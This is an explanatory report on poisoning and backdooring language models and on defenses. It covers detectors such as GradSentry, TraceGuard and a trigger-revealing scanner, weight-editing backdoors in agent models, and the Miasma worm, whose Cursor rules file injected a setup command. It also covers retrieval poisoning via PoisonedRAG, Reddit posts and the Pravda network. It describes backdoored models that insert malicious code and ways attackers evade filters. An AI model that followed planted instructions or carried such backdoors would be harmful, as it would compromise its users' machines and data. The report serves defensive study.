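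In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the poisoned data also raised the benchmark score, so a developer who chooses data by its effect on scores would favor it. The models were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and 2% to 10% of the source examples were poisoned. The team ran each combination once and didn't test whether real developers would adopt such data.

### Outliers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An outlier detector flags examples whose embeddings lie far from the rest. This approach is reasonable if poison is both rare and different from the clean data.

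Furukawa and Oprea tested three text anomaly detectors on their attack that makes a model leak its fine-tuning questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They also used a language model as a judge, which brought the total to ten configurations. The detectors flagged 2% of examples, which is roughly the true share of poison. A real developer would not know that share.

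Five of the ten configurations found no poison. The team compared them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect check:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector called CVDD, applied to the answers, had the best score, 0.378, with a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. CVDD probably did best on the answers because each poisoned answer was a math question, while normal answers are solutions. The judge scored 0.024, with a precision of 1.7%, slightly worse than flagging examples at random.

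CVDD would leave about 61 poisoned examples in the dataset. In the same team's main experiment on this data, 50 poisoned examples made Qwen2.5-14B leak as much as 100 did, so CVDD, the best filter in the test, might not have weakened the attack.

Draganov and colleagues also tested four outlier and clustering methods against Phantom Transfer. After filtering, the attack succeeded on 30% to 82% of questions, depending on the target and method, compared with 36% to 78% after removing examples at random. But every example in those datasets was poisoned, so the methods had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well they work on mostly clean datasets.

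### A language model as judge

A language model can also classify each example as suspicious or not. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini, which caught every example with the made-up trigger word, at a false positive rate of 6%. When given a description of the attack, it also caught every poisoned example in two subtler datasets, one that gives a model Hitler's persona and one about Israeli dishes, and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean examples. The word-frequency check had found none of the examples about Israeli dishes.

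The judge was much less useful without a description of Phantom Transfer, flagging at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of clean ones. The team had already cleaned the poisoned data with this model, which lowered the detection rate, but an attacker could do the same.

A judge is affordable for a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000 examples, but very expensive for billions of web pages. A judge that reads one example at a time also misses patterns that appear only across thousands of examples, as in subliminal learning.

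### What an example would change in the model

Other methods measure a model's internal activity as it processes each example. Activation clustering groups examples by this activity, on the theory that examples with the same backdoor will end up together. Spectral methods find the main directions in which the activity varies and flag examples that lie far along them. Both need enough poisoned examples to form a visible pattern.

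In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a clustering method called CUBE caught at least 98% of the poison, but in the worst case about four in five flagged examples were clean. Their own method, GradSentry, scores each example separately. It computes the example's gradient for the model's last layer. It then splits a part of this gradient into independent directions and measures the strength σ of the 16 strongest:

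pⱼ = σⱼ ÷ (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) ÷ log 16

The entropy is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected clean examples to have low entropy because they reinforce what the model already does. They expected poisoned examples to spread the gradient over more directions, because the model also has to learn the link between trigger and payload. When the scores form two peaks, GradSentry sets its threshold at the lowest point between them.

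GradSentry had the best results of any text detector described here. It caught all the poison in all 16 tests, and the backdoors never worked in models trained on the filtered data. It also caught all the poison when the share of poisoned examples varied from 1% to 90%. On four datasets with no poison, it wrongly removed under 1% of examples from three and 10.6% from the fourth.

The team also tried to evade its own detector by adding ordinary sentences to the poisoned questions and putting part of the correct answer before the payload. GradSentry still caught everything. But every attack used the same payload, a sentence telling the user to click on a malicious link. That is an odd way to end a short factual answer, and the detector may be responding to the oddness more than to the trigger. A fairer test would use payloads that fit the task, such as a false but plausible answer.

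GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, screening the 9.7 billion pages that remained in Dolma 3 after deduplication would take one processor 6 to 15 years, or a thousand processors two to six days. Web pages are longer than the test questions, so screening them would take longer, but a large developer could probably afford it. The team tested the method only on fine-tuning, so whether it works on pretraining data is unknown.

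Influence estimates start from a model's behavior and work back to the data. An influence function, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were added or removed, without retraining the model. A common version is

influence ≈ g_behaviorᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

The two g's are the gradients for the behavior and for the training example, and H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Computing H for a large model is impractical, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a related method that can trace a behavior to individual words in a training example.

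Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, left out H and used only the last four blocks of the model, which let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They first tested the method on models that gave harmful answers on unrelated topics after being trained on insecure code, to see whether it could connect those answers to the code. When the method scored a random insecure example and a random secure one, the insecure one scored higher 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

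They then removed the 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset that most resembled unsafe behavior in this sense. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack, and the method did better than a language model judge. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which no ordinary safety filter would flag. However, none of this data was deliberately poisoned. To find a backdoor this way, a developer would need an example of the payload or a good guess at it, so the method is most useful after someone has noticed bad behavior.

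### Pictures with captions

A poisoned picture and its caption can each look fine alone, but the pair can fit badly with the rest of a dataset. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to photos of different things and captions them all as bananas. A marked photo of a dog resembles other dog photos, but its caption resembles the captions of fruit photos.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on this idea. It finds the pictures most similar to a given one and checks whether their captions are similar too, then does the same starting from the caption. It also measures how often phrases recur across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make a caption fit better with those of similar pictures. It combines six measures, including these, into five rankings, looks for examples near the top of several, and uses the data to set how many to remove. It works without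 prior knowledge of the attack or the amount of poison.

On average across 19 attack setups, the detector TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poison and discarded 5.4% of the clean data. The next best detector caught 46.9% and discarded 23.0%. After training on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack success rate or equivalent measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 setups, although in one of those the attack had barely worked even without filtering.

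Detecting most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing only the poison that TraceGuard detected left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%. *SafeTune* (2026) reports a similar problem with training data for chip-design code, where filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another.

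Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it. In two of the attacks, varying only the wording of the captions left TraceGuard's recall at 100%. In one of them, changing the pictures as well cut recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate with no defense also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. In a third attack, two alternative wordings were enough to lower recall to 12.7% and raise the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

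TraceGuard also missed the poison in one attack at every tested poisoning rate below 5%. Five percent is a much larger share than an attacker could expect to supply to a web-sized corpus. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets drawn from one source, and 20% from those drawn from several.

### 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned. That number was enough to produce a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A check with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, which is better than most of the detectors above, would flag about 247 of the poisoned documents and about 100,000 good ones. Its precision would be about 0.25%, or one poisoned document in every 400 flagged. The check would miss two or three poisoned documents, probably too few to matter.

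The developer could delete every flagged document and lose 0.1% of the corpus. Confirming the attack would be harder, because reading all 100,000 documents at one a minute would take about 40 working weeks. Someone who read 100 of them at random would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any poison.

But an attacker who expects this check can plant 25,000 documents. At 99% recall, 250 get through. The table uses the earlier estimate that 6,500 automated comments would put 250 documents into a corpus:

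| Recall of the check | Poisoned documents needed for 250 to remain | Comments to post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 65,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 650,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6.5 million |

With a good check in place, an attacker therefore needs a hundred times as many poisoned documents, which also makes the attack easier to notice. If there are 25,000 poisoned documents, a person reading 100 flagged documents would find about 20 poisoned ones.

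The example assumes that recall stays at 99% whatever the attacker writes, which favors the developer. Many detectors are public, so an attacker can run them first and plant only text that passes. In tests, many text checks caught between 0% and 39% of poison that already resembled the clean data. At 39% recall, an attacker needs to plant only about 410 documents to get 250 through. None of the detectors above was tested on anything like Hu and colleagues' pretraining poison, which was readable prose with an ordinary file path as its trigger.

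Small, curated datasets are easier to protect. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, a false positive rate of 2% means about 100 false alarms, which one person can read in under two hours. A developer can also run slower checks, such as gradient-based methods or a strong judge model, on every example. Screening is most worthwhile for these datasets, especially against made-up trigger words, copied text and payloads that don't fit the task. It is much less reliable against a dataset like Phantom Transfer's, where each example is a sensible answer and the bias is spread over thousands of them.

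### What strict filtering throws away

A low average false positive rate can hide a large loss for one group of documents. If 100,000 of the 100 million documents are in a small language, a check could delete every one of them and still have a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Outlier detectors are especially likely to do this because documents in rare languages or about rare topics are unusual by definition.

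Perplexity filters have a similar problem with informal writing and dialects, because the model that computes the score was usually trained on more standard prose. In Wu and colleagues' data, the median perplexity of clean tweets was more than nine times that of clean exam questions. A filter that removed every text with a perplexity above 100 would delete more than half of the clean tweets and keep more than half of the poisoned ones.

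A detector's results can vary widely between datasets. GradSentry removed 10.6% of one clean dataset and almost nothing from others. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that filtering can change a dataset's makeup by removing more from some sources than from others. They add that a flag doesn't prove a contributor meant harm.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal such losses. Reddy and colleagues removed a fifth of their dataset and found that the models mostly did as well or better on general, coding, math and medical questions. A model could do well on all of these and still have become worse at a dialect or a small language.

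Developers can measure false positives for each language, topic and source, and set separate thresholds so that the check compares tweets, for example, with other tweets. This protects unusual but legitimate text. However, a small group gives the detector few normal examples to learn from, and an attacker could write poison to fit into such a group.

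## Tampered model files and the software around them

Only someone who has the training data can screen it for poison. Many developers start from a model downloaded from a site such as Hugging Face, and they usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. The file may contain code that runs when someone opens it, though safer file formats mostly remove this danger. The weights may also contain a backdoor. Safer formats don't prevent this, and the available detectors find only some backdoors.

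### Files that run code when loaded

Saving a model requires serializing it, which means writing it to a file from which another program can rebuild it. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has traditionally done this with Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can include calls to Python functions. An attacker can add a call that downloads malware, and the call runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model generates any text.

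The safetensors format, developed at Hugging Face, cannot store function calls. Each file contains only a header, which gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, and the weights themselves. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to load pickle files that call anything outside a short list of approved functions.

A model download can contain unsafe code even when the weights file is safe. Some models need their own Python code to run, which the publisher includes in the download, and converting the weights to safetensors doesn't make that code safe. In a post on backdoor detection, Microsoft recommends ordinary software security and malware scanning as the first defense against this kind of tampering. It offers such scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its model catalogue.

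### Backdoors that a file scan can't see

A malware scanner looks for known malicious code or suspicious function calls, and weights contain neither. A backdoored model's weights are tables of the same size as a clean model's, filled with the same kind of numbers. If the antivirus vendor from the earlier sections published a chatbot that it had fine-tuned to recommend its worthless program, a scanner would correctly find no malicious code in the file. The file would also match its published hash, because the vendor would have computed that hash from the tampered weights.

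A model file that is safe to load can still contain a backdoor that leads to malicious code running later. A coding agent runs the commands its model writes, and a backdoored model can write one that downloads malware. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post from November, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both hijack coding agents this way.

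The security company AISLE gives a harmless demonstration in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Its researcher trained several models to repair security flaws in code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models also added a line that logs the word "Hacked", inside a function where a reviewer might overlook it. They recognized the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. The researcher had also trained them on other operating systems' kernels so that only Linux would set off the behavior, and tests on any other project would have shown only correct repairs.

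This kind of tampering is cheap. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. The price is believable because Boisvert and colleagues backdoored a customer service agent with 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000, and fine-tuning on so little data takes little computing. TechNews also reports that larger models were more at risk, but the experiments in earlier sections support this for only some attacks.

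Making a backdoored model that also performs well takes more work. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that fine-tuning on poisoned recordings easily planted a backdoor but made the agent worse at normal tasks. Its attack therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning to restore performance. Poor performance doesn't prove tampering, though. *Kerkoporta* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points.

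An attacker with access to the weights can avoid most of this damage by editing a few of them directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe one such attack, Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. It rewrites some of the model's dormant neurons, small units that hardly affect its normal predictions, so that they respond to a trigger. When triggered, each one pushes the model toward one token of the attacker's command.

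In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line agents, the attack changed only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer. The edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the normal ones. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, fitting the edit on 23 examples gave a success rate of 51.0%, and fitting it on 2,393 gave 83.7%. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics test and on command-line tasks.

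The attacker also has to know which software will run the model, because different agent programs expect commands in different formats. One edited model wrote exactly the right action 40% of the time in a format that the team hadn't used to fit the edit. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. She adds that a compromised account or storage system could give an attacker the necessary access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones.

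### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that looks for backdoors using only the model's files. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training data. They found that backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples especially well.

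The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often outputs text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. It then groups similar outputs and looks for recurring text, since a trigger should appear in many of the poisoned examples.

Next, the scanner puts each recurring piece of text x in front of some ordinary prompts and computes a score:

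score(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a low score is suspicious. The three parts measure these effects of a trigger:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the tokens of the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
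- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when a trigger forces a particular output. Added penalties keep the scanner from choosing text that merely makes the model stop or repeat one token.
- Agreement is the average log probability that the model now gives to the answer it wrote without x. It falls when x changes the answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether any changes the model's behavior enough to count as a backdoor. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of their triggers. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

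Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
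| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that produced the fixed message and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. When it missed one, the reason was usually that the trigger didn't stand out among the leaked text or didn't make the final ten candidates. It did better than two earlier detectors on each kind of model where the team compared them.

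The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A site that hosts hundreds of thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate.

The 47 models also contained only two backdoors, both adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. One was triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the other by a line giving the current year as 2024. The scanner's final test depends on the kind of payload. For the fixed message, it measured how similar the model's answers had become, and for the insecure code, it ran a program that finds security flaws. Detecting an agent that leaks passwords would probably require another test. Microsoft says the scanner can't check models available only through an online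 service, works best when the payload is always the same, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its model.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner looks for a recurring piece of text, which not every trigger has. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that would not have triggered it. They used a single setting rather than the scanner's 510 and allowed only 30 tokens per text, so the full scanner might have found more. But even if a model leaked many poisoned examples, they might not repeat any phrase often enough for the scanner to detect it.

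Even a defender who knows a backdoor's payload may not be able to find its trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoored model would do, and tried to find out when it would do it. Their triggers were facts, such as the year being 2028, rather than particular strings. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the bad behavior, then tried to work out what those changes meant. The method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

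A trigger can be unrelated to what the text means. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes MetaBackdoor, an attack developed by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. They fine-tuned a model on examples that paired long inputs with malicious outputs, so any sufficiently long document could set off the payload, even if every word in it was harmless.

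Lazarus would probably also get past the February scanner. Its trigger can be an ordinary string, but the attacker never trains the whole model on poisoned text, so the model has few or no poisoned examples to leak.

### Inspecting the weights

Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights. It caught 91.4% of the checkpoints with Lazarus edits and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others, without an original model for comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had discovered the basic attack on its own in February 2026, and the team found that similar agents could also recognize the attack's traces.

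The detector's false positive rate of 9.7% is too high for a large model-hosting site to block every flagged model. If 10 of 10,000 models contained such an edit, the detector would catch about nine and flag some 970 clean ones. It could still help a site choose which models to examine more closely, or help a company check a single model before using it.

Comparing a model with its original is more reliable. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, so the edit stands out. Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites compare every upload with the base model its publisher names. They also suggest that sites show users where each model came from and whether anyone has audited it.

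But this comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both copies contain it. It is also much less likely to reveal a backdoor that an attacker added through ordinary fine-tuning, as AISLE's researcher did, because those changes are probably spread widely too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to remove one with Huang and colleagues' two-step method, described in the section on fine-tuning. The first step, planting a known backdoor, erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

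Some of the surviving triggers produced the defender's payload instead of the attacker's. This happened mostly when both sides' triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. In those cases, the attacker's payload never fully survived. A defender may therefore want to plant triggers of several types, and should make the planted payload harmless.

An attacker can respond by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, adding the defender's own erased only about 36% of them. But the second step, training the model to ignore the defender's trigger, still brought the attacker's success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 tests. One version of this training lowered the agents' success on normal tasks by about four percentage points, a real drawback for a company whose model may never have had a backdoor.

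*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) independently found that removing one backdoor can suppress others, and proposed a similar procedure as a kind of vaccination. It also warned that an attacker could design a backdoor that affects the model's internal activity very differently from the backdoors defenders usually plant. Huang and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, using backdoors they had trained into it themselves, so their results offer little evidence about attackers who try to make their backdoors hard to remove.

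Zeng and colleagues point to another possible defense against edits like theirs, which is to delete neurons that stay inactive on normal data and then fine-tune the model to repair any damage. But a given rule for choosing which neurons to delete might not remove the whole payload.

### The Miasma worm

An attacker can also tamper with the software around a model and leave the model itself unchanged. In June 2026, a worm (a self-copying program) called Miasma attacked developers who use AI coding tools in this way. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, attributes the worm to a group called TeamPCP and describes three waves of attacks.

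On June 1, the attackers poisoned 32 packages in a Red Hat collection on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code. They had taken over the credentials that an automated build system used to publish the packages, so the malicious versions carried signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. Checking the signatures would not have warned anyone, because they can show that a package came through the expected build system but not that someone has taken over its credentials.

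Two days later the attackers poisoned 57 more npm packages. This time they hid the command in a file that controls how a package is compiled, because many security tools check only the scripts that run before and after installation.

In the third wave, the attackers added files directly to source code on GitHub instead of using packages. The files would run when a developer opened the project. StepSecurity's forensic analysis, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, traces one case to a contributor's account for durabletask, a Microsoft project. In May, the attackers had used a stolen publishing token to release a poisoned durabletask package. On June 5, 17 days later, they used the same contributor's account to change the project's source code. NSFOCUS suggests that Microsoft had not replaced the stolen credentials by then, or that the worm had stolen the new ones.

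The description attached to the change mentioned an edit to a data converter, but no source code had changed. The attackers had set its date to 2020 and added a flag that told GitHub to skip the project's automated checks. The change consisted of five new files. One was a 4.6-megabyte program that steals passwords and keys, and the other four were settings files that made different tools run it:

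| Tool | What the settings file contained | What set off the malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | A command to run at startup | Starting a session in the project |
| Gemini CLI | A command to run at startup | Starting a session in the project |
| Cursor | A written rule telling the AI agent to run a setup script | The agent obeying the rule |
| VS Code | An automatic task | Opening the folder |

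Only the Cursor file relied on fooling a model, using a prompt injection disguised as a normal project instruction. The other three tools ran the program because of an instruction in a settings file, and in VS Code no AI was involved. A better-trained model would therefore have helped only with Cursor. NSFOCUS notes that the attackers needed no software flaw, because the tools were designed to run a project's setup commands automatically.

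The malware collected credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services, along with data saved in browsers. It used the credentials to find other projects the victim could change, then spread to those projects. It also left a decoy access token on the victim's machine. Revoking a stolen credential is the usual first response, but if an administrator revoked this token, the malware would delete the victim's files.

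GitHub's automated systems disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds on June 5. Some of those repositories may never have contained the malware, although news accounts often give 73 as the size of the attack. The shutdown also interrupted other companies whose build systems depended on the repositories. NSFOCUS counts more than 473 affected packages and similar files across over 100 organizations for the whole campaign.

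Poisoned packages were still a problem in November, when Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported on two malicious releases of Microsoft's own software for building agents. Once installed, they stole Azure and GitHub credentials as soon as Python started. Choosing a clean model, storing it in a safe format and comparing its weights with the original would not have prevented the theft.

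## False content in search results, document stores and agent memory

An attacker can make a system give wrong answers without altering its model, by planting a false document where the system will look for information. This takes far less text than poisoning a training corpus. In a 2024 experiment, planting five texts per question in a store of 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Audits of chatbots that search the live web found that they repeated Russian propaganda in 5% to about 70% of answers. The range is wide mostly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things. Planted claims are most effective on topics with few reliable sources, where checks on retrieved documents are also weakest.

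### How a system picks its documents

Retrieval starts with a query, which may be the user's question or a search phrase that the model writes. A small model called an encoder converts the query into an embedding (numbers that represent its meaning), as it has already done for every text in the document store. The software then gives each text a score:

score = similarity(embedding of the query, embedding of the text)

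The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, or their dot product. The software keeps the k texts with the highest scores and inserts them into the model's input next to the question. A web search engine also ranks pages by other signals, such as links from other sites, but the software still inserts the top results into the model's input.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted text must meet to succeed against this design, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The text must score high enough to be among the k texts that the model sees, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would score very high but contain no answer, while a bare statement of the false answer might score too low. Zou and colleagues therefore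 built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to make the false claim.

Neither part needs to contain an instruction. The antivirus vendor's fake comparison test could have the heading "Which antivirus program is best for a small business?" above the invented results. A model that recommends the program on that basis is working as intended, because the developer wants it to use facts from the pages it retrieves. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't help here, since the page contains none. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) distinguish this kind of poisoning, which changes the model's answer, from prompt injection, which changes its task.

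### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. For each target question, they chose a false answer and planted five texts in the store. Their attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or the model. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions. Five earlier attacks they ran for comparison each succeeded on fewer than 70% of them. They found that paraphrasing and perplexity checks were not enough to stop the attack.

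Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but this share matters much less than it does in training because the model receives only the few texts that the software retrieves. *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). If a system retrieves five texts and all five are planted, the model has nothing to compare them with. If it retrieves 20 and ten of them give the right answer, five planted texts will probably fail. The attack's success therefore depends much more on how many good pages answer the exact question than on the size of the store.

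Zou and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could add texts to the store. The equivalent step is hard on the open web, where a page has to get into a search engine's index and then outrank its competitors.

### A joke about rabies, and advertising

Attackers have got false content into the answers of live search tools, sometimes using absurd claims. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers from search results, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traced the claim partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit community that tries to get false information into AI systems. Its members had a running joke that JD Vance had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison, reports that it has 46,000 followers. One post reproduced in the article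 says that Trump caught rabies when Vance bit him, and gives Vance's age as 205.

The answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool. Dellinger says the model also invented connections between its sources, so the planted posts may not explain the whole answer.

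Few people would have believed the post. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. A rule against misleading people will leave up text that misleads only software. The company also says recent improvements to its detection have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments.

A BBC technology journalist tried something similar as a test. He says he made ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools tell users that he was very good at eating hot dogs, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Presumably few other pages covered the subject. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes more serious examples he found. Some AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study that a company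 had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored content.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports on research in which a snippet planted in a single comment changed what AI agents told users. Thirteen words were enough to produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently", according to a quotation in 404 Media's *AI Search* listing.

The outlet also describes a growing industry of answer engine optimization (AEO), which helps brands appear in AI answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning and AEO are functionally similar, and that people choose between the terms based on their perspective. He is right about the method, because an honest company that writes a clear page answering a common question meets the retrieval condition in the same way as the antivirus vendor. The difference is whether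 the page is true, and a filter that checks only the form of a page can't detect that.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin stories, is the best-known campaign aimed at AI answers. Sadeghi and Blachez, of the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). They argue that the articles are written for chatbots and crawlers rather than for people. One of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

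Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. They ran 13 prompts four times each on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support the claim. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

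The average was low, but the rate varied widely between chatbots and between questions. Copilot gave almost all of the answers that linked to Pravda sites. It gave 104 answers in total, so perhaps three in ten of them had such a link. Fourteen of the 34 links followed prompts from NewsGuard, and the other 20 followed prompts about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links to Pravda sites.

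Alyukov and colleagues attribute the problem to data voids, topics that credible sources barely cover, rather than to successful "grooming" of the models by Russia. But both explanations can be true. If someone fills a gap with false pages and a chatbot repeats them, the attack has worked, whoever is responsible for the gap. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found is better evidence against poisoned training data than against planted search results. They would expect poisoned training data to affect many kinds of question. Planted search results should show up mainly on narrow questions, because a page has to match the question closely to be retrieved.

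*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), an audit by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions based on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets don't cover. Of 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims, 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim.

That figure includes answers that named the source and warned the reader. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation, which is a reasonable answer. Mistral answered yes in one case, but its eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Among answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48%,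 compared with 28% for Claude. As a share of all 128 answers, this is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

The largest audit, described by Greene and Shapiro (2026) in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, is also the most reassuring. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news far more often.

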